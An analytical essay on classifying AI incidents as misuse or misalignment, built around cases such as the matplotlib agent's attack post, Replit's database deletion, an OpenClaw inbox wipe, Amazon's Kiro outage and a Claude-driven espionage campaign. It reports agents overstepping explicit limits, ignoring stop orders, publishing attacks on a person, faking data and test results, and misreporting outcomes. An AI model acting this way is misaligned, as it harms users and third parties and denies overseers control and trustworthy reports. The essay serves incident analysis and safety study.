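# Why real AI incidents resist classification as misalignment or misuse

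## What misuse and misalignment mean, and what the distinction assumes

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then gathered material about him and published a blog post attacking him by name, as Shambaugh recounted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Its anonymous operator later said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, although the agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down."

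An agent is an AI model with a goal and tools, such as a browser or a command line, that it uses over many steps. Both of the usual terms for AI harm seem to fit what this one did. *Misuse* is harm that a person using the system intended, so the term would apply if the operator ordered the attack. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims or takes actions that its developer or operator did not intend, for reasons other than lack of ability. It would apply if the agent attacked Shambaugh unprompted. Shambaugh wrote of "misaligned AI behavior". In a later instalment, which the AI Incident Database reproduces under *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that an operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI.

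### Senses of the two words

Companies also use "misuse" for any use that breaks their terms of service, whether or not the user meant harm. A user who gets around an age limit or a content filter out of curiosity has misused the product in this sense. So when a company says a customer misused its product, it may not be claiming anything about what the customer wanted.

Some security researchers apply the word "misuse" to the agent's own actions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines "capability misuse" as an agent's use of a legitimate capability for an action that does not serve its task. In its example, an agent authorized to fix a storage overflow deletes the production database, which holds the live data a business runs on. The deletion counts as capability misuse if the agent was still trying to free up space, but as "task drift" if it had abandoned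 the repair and made destruction its objective. The command looks the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to know what the agent was pursuing to choose the label.

"Misalignment" varies with the party whose wishes serve as the standard:

- **The developer's wishes.** Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, count a system as misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developer.
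- **The user's wishes.** In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) the standard is the user's request. An agent that a user asks to request $30, and that sends money away instead, is misaligned. So is one that meets a vague instruction, picks a reading without asking, and pays overdue tickets that the user never told it to pay.
- **Society's wishes.** *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant that disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense is misaligned, even if it does exactly what that favoured party wants.

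The four-party view also covers products that serve the company at the customer's expense, which Gabriel and Keeling (2025) call "Type 4 misalignment", according to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026). Under this view, the same act can be aligned with one party and misaligned with another. A chatbot that helps a fraudster write to victims does what its user wants but fails its developer and the public. If society's wishes are the standard, much misuse is also misalignment, even in straightforward cases.

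### From accidents to four areas of risk

The distinction between misuse and misalignment grew out of an older one between misuse and accidents. By 2019, writers on AI risk usually divided it into those two categories, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Misuse covered unethical uses, most clearly malicious ones, such as faked videos made to disrupt politics. Accidents covered harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a crash caused by a self-driving car misinterpreting its surroundings.

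Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division made people focus on the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that went wrong. Their main example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which means looking at how incentives and competition push even competent, well-meaning people towards risky choices. Where changing one person's behaviour would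 barely reduce the danger, they argued, it is more useful to ask what made the situation so dangerous than what triggered the accident.

They meant structural risk as a way of looking at any risk. Jess Whittlestone and a co-author repeated the point in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* because other writers had begun to treat structural risk as a separate category of cases and to ask what share of the total it made up.

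The 2025 DeepMind paper treated structural risks as a separate area. It also divided the older category of accidents by whether the system "knew" what it was doing. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match very skilled people across a wide range of tasks, but its areas apply to AI harm in general.

| Area | What happens | Where Shah and colleagues look for a remedy |
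|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | Keeping dangerous capabilities from bad actors: training models to refuse, monitoring, restricted access, protection against theft of the model |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | Better oversight during training, then controls that limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway |
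| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | Ordinary safety engineering: testing, more capable systems, checks on actions, release in stages |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault | New norms and institutions |

"Knowing" is a technical term in this scheme, and it covers things that the system could never put into words. A harmful output counts as misaligned if the reason for it could in principle be detected in the system or its training, and if the designers would not endorse that reason. A lending model that marks down minority applicants is misaligned by this test. If the reason lies in surroundings that nobody described to the system, the output is a mistake. The paper's example is an AI system that tells a joke about death, funny in most settings, to a user at a funeral.

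Shah and colleagues set the boundaries between areas by grouping harms that similar measures could prevent, and the measures against a hostile person differ from those against a misaligned model. One defence against misuse is a safeguard classifier, a program that estimates how likely a request or answer is to cause harm so that the developer can block or review it. Such classifiers do little about a model that has learned bad aims in training. For that problem, the developer has to examine how the training worked.

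Much of that training is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues, who call this "specification gaming", imagine a programming system that is rewarded for each code change reviewers approve and learns to write mediocre tests that its own code will easily pass. The flaw is in the model, but it arose because people rewarded the wrong thing, so even a textbook case of misalignment involves human error.

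A wrong diagnosis can increase risk as well as waste effort. A model that follows its user's wishes more faithfully also follows the wishes of a malicious user. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. The remedies partly overlap, since DeepMind's plans against misuse and misalignment both include monitoring and limits on access. Shah and colleagues add that their list of risk areas is "not a categorization" and that many concrete scenarios will mix the areas, in which case they would apply the measures for each.

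### Two objections to sorting by intent

Five years earlier, Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, had questioned the distinction in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020). She took the usual definitions to depend on who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, in misalignment the AI wanted it and its makers did not, and in an accident nobody in power wanted it but it happened through error. She then described Bob, a businessman deciding whether to buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His firm will thrive with the system and struggle without it. Bob suspects that if firms keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as firms run petrol vehicles while believing in climate change. In the end the systems spend all the resources of the universe on keeping a host of twenty-first-century businesses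 nominally successful, and the future is worthless to everyone else.

In this story, the machines' own values win, which points to misalignment. But that happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which points to misuse, and the legislators and engineers who left the decision to Bob may have blundered, which points to an accident. Grace concluded that Bob and the AI "chose it together", each needing the other, and that because outcomes come from interacting choices, it may make no sense to trace them to one party's values.

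How well the example works depends on how much Bob's choice affects the outcome. If his competitors will buy the same system whatever he does, his purchase changes almost nothing, and the case looks like the structural problem that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described the year before. Readers replied to Grace that the categories remain useful because fixing either Bob's fault or the machine's would have averted the disaster.

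In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objected to dividing existential risk ("x-risk"), the danger that AI destroys humanity, into the older categories of accident and misuse. He argued that most of this risk is structural, like climate change, and he expected companies to deploy dangerous systems negligently because they stood to gain. In his view, calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone intended it. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he argued, but most people will trade some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He later added that he could accept both words and objected to their use as the only two options.

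In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people do assign blame for what they call accidents, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" was the word that implied no one was to blame. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but still found "structural" the better description of reality.

Steven Byrnes defended the distinction. If an AI kills everyone, he argued, the people who turned it on either wanted that or did not, and newcomers to the subject so readily assume a villain that people need a way to say that nobody intended the harm. Rob Bensinger agreed. In mixed cases, such as when somebody tries to become dictator with an AI they cannot control, he would classify the disaster as an accident, because what a person wanted from the AI hardly matters if they were unable to get it.

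Krueger asked whether "intend" here meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could have predicted it. He wrote that a known side effect is not an accident. A comment under Whittlestone's post lists long-established legal terms that draw finer distinctions: intent, "oblique intent" for a known side effect, recklessness for a known chance of one, negligence for a chance that the person should have known about, and accident for what nobody could have expected. By these definitions, Bob's offence is oblique intent, or perhaps recklessness, since he only suspects what will happen.

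Byrnes described a war in which each country's AI tries to win, as its generals wish, and the fighting kills everyone. He agreed that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes this case, but still distinguished between an AI doing things its designers specifically intended and an AI doing things they never wanted. In the fuller record of the thread, he called this distinction "pretty solid" rather than "rock solid" and treated unclear situations as edge cases. Krueger thought it was less solid than it seemed because people's intentions are best understood as incomplete specifications. A general who wants victory, for example, hasn't considered most of the ways an AI might achieve it and so has no wish about them.

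Byrnes's question, whether the person who switched the agent on wanted the attack, has an answer in the matplotlib case. The operator said no, and Shambaugh thought that account was more likely true than not, although he could not verify it. The answer settles less than it would have in 2023, when Byrnes had in mind a single team that builds an AI and turns it on. Rathbun's operator had built none of the models; they ran OpenClaw, a ready-made agent program, and switched among models from several companies. Even if the operator did not want the attack, it could have come from the personality file, the model's own judgement or a lack of supervision.

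### Four questions for every case

Grace, Krueger's critics and the DeepMind paper disagree about a good deal, but the classes they discuss all assume that a harm can be explained by what one party wanted, or by the fact that nobody wanted it. In DeepMind's diagram, the "key driver" of misuse is an adversarial user, and the key driver of misalignment is an adversarial AI. The assumption causes no problem when a hacker orders an attack and the model carries it out as told. It fails when a harm required several parties and none of them intended it.

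*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives examples of agents that cause harm although their operators meant none. A company tells an agent to stop customers from leaving, and the agent finds that making them feel guilty works well and escalates to harassment. A badly configured agent that monitors prices floods another firm's servers with requests. A third agent reads a web page on which an outsider has planted instructions, and begins sending private data away. Planting instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. It is hard to classify by intent because the person who intended the harm was neither the user nor the developer.

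An investigator can separately examine four contributions to any incident: what the user intended, what the instructions included and omitted, what the model did, and how the system was deployed. In the MJ Rathbun incident, most of the evidence comes from the operator's statement and the agent's files, both of which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

The operator wanted an agent that would find and fix bugs in scientific software, and called the project a kind of social experiment. They left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. These facts suggest curiosity or indifference more than malice, but they do not rule malice out.

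The personality file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, to "call things out" and not to be an asshole. The operator had also asked for frequent blog posts and tended to answer the agent's questions with remarks such as "you respond, dont ask me". Nothing the operator published covered what to do when a maintainer refuses the agent's code.

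**What did the model choose?** If the operator's account is true, nobody told the agent to investigate Shambaugh, write about his character or publish the result. These steps would then be model initiative, meaning steps the model chose without instruction. The agent later published an apology and attacked nobody else.

**How did people deploy the system?** A deployment choice is a decision by the developer or operator about access, safeguards, monitoring or release. The operator ran the agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what a program can reach. The sandbox protected the operator's data but let the agent publish on the open internet under its own accounts, and nobody checked the posts first. Because the operator rotated between models from different companies, no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

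Even when the contributions are separated, the boundary between them can be unclear. OpenClaw lets an agent rewrite its own personality file, and the operator said they did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to this agent's file or took its final form. If the operator wrote the line, it was an instruction, but if the agent added it, it was the model's choice, made possible by the operator's deployment. Shambaugh thought the operator had most likely supplied several of the lines and the agent had edited and added to them.

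## Coding and office agents that deleted what their users wanted kept

MJ Rathbun's instructions didn't cover the behavior that caused the trouble, but Jason Lemkin gave his agent written limits, partly in capital letters, and it still deleted his database. Lemkin is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people building business-software companies. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, an online service whose agent writes apps from descriptions in ordinary language, a practice programmers call vibe coding. He wanted a working app and no outsider interfered, so there was no misuse in the sense of intended harm. Commentators have blamed the model, Replit and Lemkin himself.

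### The Replit deletion

Lemkin gave himself 30 days to build the app. Gil writes in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent was overwriting parts of the app on its own, writing fake reports and adding invented people to the data. It had also built a fake algorithm that made the system appear to work. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on 17 July that the agent had spent the day hiding bugs behind fake data. It had also misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check that one piece of a program works.

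His standing instructions, in a file called replit.md, forbade any change without his explicit permission and required the agent to show him each proposed change first, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. He had also declared a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to alter the system. The agent could still alter it, and because Replit used one database for preview, testing and production, the agent's experiments ran on the live app's records. In its own account, SaaStr called this the biggest problem and admitted that the team had never realized there was only one database.

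On 18 July Lemkin announced that the database was gone. In screenshots he posted, the agent wrote that the database had appeared empty and that it had "panicked" and run a command, `npm run db:push`, without permission. The deletion removed 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, because it had destroyed every version and because rollback, Replit's function for returning a project to an earlier state, did not cover databases. This was false, and Lemkin restored the data with a rollback, as he reported the next day in posts quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

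Almost everything public about the deletion comes from Lemkin's posts, and The Stack noted that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The agent's talk of panic is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process behind the act. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the severity of what it had done, and it answered 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. His question probably influenced that rating as much as the deletion did.

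Gil and TechTarget both say fake data appeared before the deletion, and The Register lists the 4,000 fictional people as a separate error. Some retellings nevertheless treat the fake data as a cover-up. Huang (2026), for example, writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the agent fabricated four thousand user records to cover the damage. It is also unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters told the agent not to do. SaaStr connects them with code changes during the freeze, while The Register quotes him on them straight after describing the fictional people. In both accounts, the agent did what he had prohibited.

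Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised a postmortem. He did not blame the customer. He said that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which would explain its false claim about recovery. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit introduced separate databases for development and production, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code. The company also gave the agent access to its documentation.

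SaaStr agreed that separate databases would have prevented the loss, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. On 20 July, Lemkin had posted that nobody could enforce a freeze in apps of this kind, and the agent broke his latest one seconds later. All the announced remedies changed the system around the model. Replit had less control over the model itself, because Lemkin's project ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

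### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 an agent running on OpenClaw, the program that MJ Rathbun's operator had used, deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had told it to look through her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026).

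Yue's real inbox was much larger, and in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) she explained that its size had triggered compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a session outgrows the limit, the agent program summarizes the earlier part and the model continues from the summary. Yue said her original instruction was lost in this step.

The agent began deleting mail in bulk. A note in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything from before 15 February that was not already on a list of messages to keep. Yue messaged it from her phone four times between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., first asking what it was doing and then ordering it to stop, but the commands continued. She had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent to stop it. TechBriefly reports that she lost more than 200 emails, but the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident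 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete.

This case differs from Replit in the explanation for the broken rule. Yue's instruction had apparently dropped out of the text the model was working from. Lemkin's rule was still in the project, and when he questioned the agent afterwards, it cited the rule. That does not prove the rule was in the text the model was working from when it ran the command, because an agent can reopen a file later.

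### Amazon's outage

In the Amazon case, neither the Financial Times nor Amazon reports that anyone had forbidden the agent to delete anything. The agent was Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon makes, sells and uses internally, and the outage occurred at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Financial Times based its report on four people familiar with the matter and on several employees. Amazon had given the newspaper a statement before the report appeared, and it published a rebuttal the day after.

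| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 to a system that customers use | A brief, "extremely limited" event that hit Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions |
| What Kiro did | Decided to "delete and recreate the environment" after engineers let it make changes | No mention of this decision in the rebuttal |
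| Why it was able to | The tool had the engineer's permissions, and nobody required a second person's approval | A misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected; by default Kiro asks before it acts |
| Cause | Engineers let an agent fix a problem "without intervention", according to a senior employee who called the outages foreseeable | User error, which could have happened with any developer tool or by hand |
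| A second outage | An earlier disruption involved another Amazon AI tool | At first, that this too was user error and affected no customer-facing AWS service; later, that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false" |

The two versions agree more than the rebuttal's tone suggests. Both describe an engineer with too much access, and both point to a missing review, either directly or through Amazon's later decision to require peer review for access to production systems. They differ on whether it mattered that the tool was an AI agent.

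Amazon's comparison of Kiro with any other tool is right about the permission, since anyone using that role could have deleted the environment on which the service ran. But an ordinary tool carries out the command that somebody types, whereas, if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro chose the remedy itself. Amazon did not address that claim in its reply. Amazon developed and operated the tool and also employed its user, so when it called the incident "user error", it blamed an employee rather than a product it sells.

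A similar dispute followed in March 2026. According to CNBC reporting summarised by Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and someone removed the reference to AI before a staff meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them had involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

### Instructions and permissions

A model reads a written instruction together with the task, the code, the error messages and everything else in the session, and generates its next step from all of this text. Training makes the step likely to follow the instruction, but unless someone has built a separate check, nothing verifies that it does before the step takes effect.

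A technical permission works outside the model. If the agent's database account has no right to delete records, the database rejects the command regardless of what the model reasoned or forgot. Lemkin's freeze and Yue's rule were only instructions to the agent. A permission could have enforced Yue's rule, because an agent that can read mail but not delete it can still suggest what to delete.

Permissions allow or block whole kinds of action, though. An agent that builds apps has to change databases, so Replit gave its agent a separate database to change instead of removing that ability. Engineers at a cloud company sometimes have good reason to delete an environment, but an access rule that lets them do so also permits disastrous deletions. Telling the two apart takes judgement about the particular case, which Amazon chose to require from a second person.

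Huang describes the underlying difficulty as a mismatch between levels of authorisation. A user authorises a task, such as tidying an inbox, while the software authorises operations, such as running a particular command or opening a particular system. The harm appears in the outcome, which nobody may have approved. Huang writes that an approval record could show 47 consents without showing what resulted from them.

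Yue's inbox fits this description. Searching for twenty messages and moving one to the trash are both ordinary tasks for an email assistant. A check on each operation separately would flag none of them, but repeating them until no old mail remains empties the inbox. A confirmation request before every deletion would have alerted Yue at the first message, but it would give less protection to a user who had already approved thirty sensible deletions and was clicking through the rest. A limit on total deletions, with a pause when the agent reaches it, would be closer to what the user cares about.

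The Amazon outage also fits, because deleting an environment and creating one are both routine, but the service is down between the two. Replit fits less well. Huang attributes the damage there to a series of many unchallenged operations, but by the agent's own account one command wiped the data. Lemkin had forbidden all changes, and the failure was that nothing enforced the ban.

Huang suggests having users approve the desired end state before work starts. How much this would help depends on whether the user can describe that state. An engineer could easily have written that the cost tool must stay available during the repair. Neither the Financial Times nor Amazon reports what the engineers asked for, but people often leave such conditions out because any colleague would take them for granted. Leaving them out makes the instruction underspecified, and an agent that fills the gap without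 asking is misaligned if the user's wishes are the standard.

Yue, by contrast, wanted suggestions because she had not yet decided which messages to keep, so she could not have specified the finished inbox in advance. Telling the agent to wait was sensible, but the instruction had to be in a form that would last through a long session.

### User error and access control

Some of the criticism of Lemkin is fair. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes, so he could have checked the agent's claim. According to Replit's current documentation, *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each saved state includes connected databases. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the database. He also described the project as a demo app, though one with real data and about 100 hours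 of his work in it.

Reading the manual would have made the recovery easier for Lemkin, but it would not have prevented the deletion. Replit had designed its product so that test and live data shared a database. It was also promoting the product with a story about an operations manager who had "0 coding skills". A company that seeks such customers can hardly expect them to know that professionals keep test and live data apart.

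Yue knew far more about how agents fail, and she took precautions. She tried the agent on a small inbox and deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its configuration files, though she said she might have missed one, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. If her explanation is correct, the trial run could not have exposed the fault, because the small inbox never triggered compaction. A critic could still say she should have given the agent read-only access. In the Amazon case, "user error" doesn't specify who made the error, because an engineer with broader permissions than expected may not have set those permissions.

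Poor access control explains more. In all three cases, narrower permissions would have prevented or limited the harm, and nobody would have needed to work out what was going on inside the model. That is the most useful finding for a company deciding what to fix first. But it explains only why the agents could delete things, not why they did. Replit's agent had worked on the shared database for days with the same access before wiping it on 18 July. If the agent's own report is accurate, the difference that day was that a query came back empty and the model ran a command instead of asking a question.

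### Lack of ability or misalignment

Whether these agents were misaligned or just not good enough depends on what each was capable of. Kiro's choice to delete the environment was an engineering blunder if it did not predict that this would interrupt the service, but it looks misaligned if Kiro predicted the interruption and went ahead because the repair was its goal. Neither side has published anything that shows which happened.

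There is more evidence in the Replit case. The agent may have misread the state of the database, which would be a factual error of the kind Shah and colleagues call a mistake. But Lemkin's rule only required the agent to ask before changing anything. It could do that without understanding the database, and a model that can build an app is well able to ask a question. The agent also broke the rule repeatedly, so a single slip is an unlikely explanation.

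Repetition could also result from a limit of ability, because models can lose track of a rule in a long session even when it remains in the text. An investigator with full access could try to tell which cause applied by rerunning the session many times from just before the command. If the model could state the rule and what the command would do, and still ran the command, lack of ability would no longer be a convincing explanation. Outsiders cannot attempt this without Lemkin's full prompts.

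If compaction removed Yue's rule, the first deletions look like a case of inability, because the model no longer had her instruction to wait and could not knowingly defy it. By DeepMind's test of knowledge, they would probably count as a mistake. The fault would lie mainly with the program that manages the agent's memory and whatever wrote the summary. Under a definition based on the user's wishes, the same deletions would count as misalignment, because the agent did what its user had told it not to do, whatever the reason.

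The milder reading doesn't fully explain the deletions, because forgetting a ban on deletion does not by itself lead a model to delete everything. The model must also have had some inclination to act, and a cautious assistant without instructions on deletion would have checked before discarding a large part of someone's mail. How much weight this deserves depends on how the summary described the task, which Yue has not said. If it still described the task as suggesting deletions, the model went beyond its task. If it had been reduced to something like "clean up this inbox", the model was carrying out the task as it then stood.

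The lost instruction cannot explain why her messages from the phone had no effect, because she sent them after the compaction. OpenClaw may have held them until the model finished its current run of commands, which would be a fault in the program's design. If the model did read "Stop don't do anything" and carried on, that would be much better evidence of misalignment than its failure to follow the original rule. The screenshots show that the commands continued, but not whether the model had read her messages.

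The agent's false report to Lemkin looks more like a bad guess than a cover-up. The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked, called it catastrophic, and exaggerated the damage by claiming to have destroyed every version of the database. These facts better fit Masad's explanation that the model lacked the relevant documentation, guessed at how rollback worked, and presented the guess as fact. Lemkin thought the false report was possibly worse than the deletion, and it was a serious defect, because a customer who believed it might have given up on data that a rollback could restore. People tend to read a lie as proof of a guilty mind, but this was a defect of knowledge and calibration, and it does not make the earlier deletion deliberate. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that Yue's agent later acknowledged breaking her instructions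 and apologised, but that does not show why it deleted the emails either.

The fake data and the misreported unit test from the preceding days are more troubling. The false output hid the agent's failures and made unfinished work look finished. Reward hacking would look like this to a customer, but nobody has shown that it happened on Replit. Programmers also routinely fill unfinished apps with made-up records, and a model could have learned to do this without learning to label them. That would explain the invented people more easily than the false test report.

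## A hacking campaign in which people chose the targets and an AI did most of the work

Lemkin and Yue lost data because their agents did things they had forbidden. In September 2025, a group of hackers used Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's Claude models write and run code, to attack other organisations, and the agent mostly did what they wanted. Anthropic noticed the operation in the middle of that month and made it public on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

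The hackers' part in this was misuse in both senses of the word, since they meant to steal information and broke Anthropic's usage policy. But that label doesn't cover the rest of the incident. Claude worked for hours at a time without anyone directing each step, even though its training was supposed to make it refuse such work and Anthropic monitors the service it ran on.

### Who did what

Anthropic estimates, from the pace, volume and pattern of activity, that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work. People chose the targets and approved the move from one stage to the next. In a shorter summary published under the same title, Anthropic puts human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign.

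| Stage | Claude's work | People's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered each target and misrepresented the purpose of the work |
| Survey | Catalogued the target's systems and looked for weaknesses, at several organisations in parallel | Reviewed the findings and decided whether to attack |
| Break-in | Wrote and tested the attack code, then used it once a person had approved | Approved the attack |
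| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what each one opened | Authorised the use of stolen passwords and access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take and keep |

In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took the model two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

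The 80 to 90 percent figure counts only tactical work, which excludes building the software that directed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built that software and that building it had been the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without AI. That estimate may be more useful because it describes what the hackers gained and doesn't require dividing the work into percentages.

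Claude also made mistakes, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, added in written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee that Claude had claimed successes it had not achieved (*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026, the record of a hearing on 17 December 2025). The hackers had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

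Nobody wanted the false results, so the hackers' intent cannot explain them. The results resemble the Replit agent's false statement that Lemkin's data could not be recovered, and lack of ability is again the most likely cause. In this case, however, the errors hindered a crime, so an agent that reported its results more accurately would have been more useful to the hackers and done more damage.

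### The dispute over autonomy

Anthropic's summary describes the campaign as the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), from the House Homeland Security Committee, called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its heading. The committee's website later described it as the first documented "fully automated cyberattack", a stronger claim than Anthropic had made.

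Several security researchers doubted even the original claim, or at least the evidence for it. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. He added that existing defences detect the techniques it describes. An offensive-security specialist known as djnn wrote that little in the report could be verified, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*.

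Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it has agreements with. That helps the defenders who received them, but everyone else still has to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders did not know how often people had intervened, or which tasks the AI had sped up compared with ordinary tools. The comparison with ordinary tools matters because part of Anthropic's evidence for autonomy is the AI's speed. Ordinary scanning programs also work faster than any person, and the hackers' toolkit consisted mostly of such programs. Anthropic also had to correct its speed figure. Its summary first said that the AI made thousands of requests per second, and the next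 day the company changed this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

Others wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said she would have expected them to build something in-house. She suspected they wanted to be seen, perhaps to show Washington what they could do. Graham told Congress they had used Claude because American models were the best available, and he credited that lead to US limits on chip sales to China. His explanation is plausible, but it also supported a policy that Anthropic was asking Congress to keep. Even if Saade is right about the hackers' motive, the case would still be misuse.

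The hackers' working hours are better evidence of how autonomous Claude was than the request rate. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took lunch breaks, did not work at weekends and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein and Graham cited these hours to support the attribution to China. A campaign that could run without people would not have needed to stop at weekends. The pattern suggests that Claude could work alone for hours but needed a person to start the next stage, which also fits Anthropic's account of the approvals.

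By 2026 some groups had removed part of that limit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, whose research into software weaknesses continued while its members were away. The group also ran thirteen agents that collected documents on a schedule without supervision.

Even by Anthropic's account, the hackers chose the organisations and approved the attacks. If the sceptics are right that people did more of the work in 2025 than Anthropic believes, GTG-1002 is an even clearer case of misuse. The dispute affects how much of the harm to attribute to Claude's own choices.

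### What the hackers intended and what Claude chose

Someone who breaks a window with a hammer intends to break that window, but GTG-1002's operators intended a break-in without choosing its steps. By Klein's account, they entered a target and clicked a button. Claude worked out which of the organisation's systems to examine and which stolen password opened which service. The operators learned about these steps afterwards from Claude's reports, if at all.

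In most of this, Claude was deciding how to carry out a task that people had assigned. Anthropic says the hackers told Claude to discover systems "independently", and reports no case in which it picked an organisation they had not named. There is less evidence that Claude acted on its own initiative. The best candidate is the hidden account it created in the database example, which would let the hackers back in later. Anthropic lists this among the model's "autonomous actions" but does not say whether anyone had asked for it. If nobody had, Claude added a step of its own that served the hackers' purpose.

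Graham testified that the models "still requested approval" before attacking, before using stolen passwords and before the final decisions about data. These requests could reflect restraint by Claude or stops that the hackers put into the system they built around it. The hackers had good reason to add such stops, since they could not trust Claude's results. Without seeing Claude's instructions, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have stopped unprompted.

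The hackers remain responsible for acts they did not individually choose. A person who sends accomplices to rob a bank intends the robbery without deciding which drawers they open. But the more steps the accomplices choose, the less an investigator can infer about any one step from the original intention. If passwords stolen from a technology company had also opened a hospital's records, and Claude had copied those records, the hackers would have caused that theft but might not have wanted it or known about it. There is no evidence that this happened in 2025.

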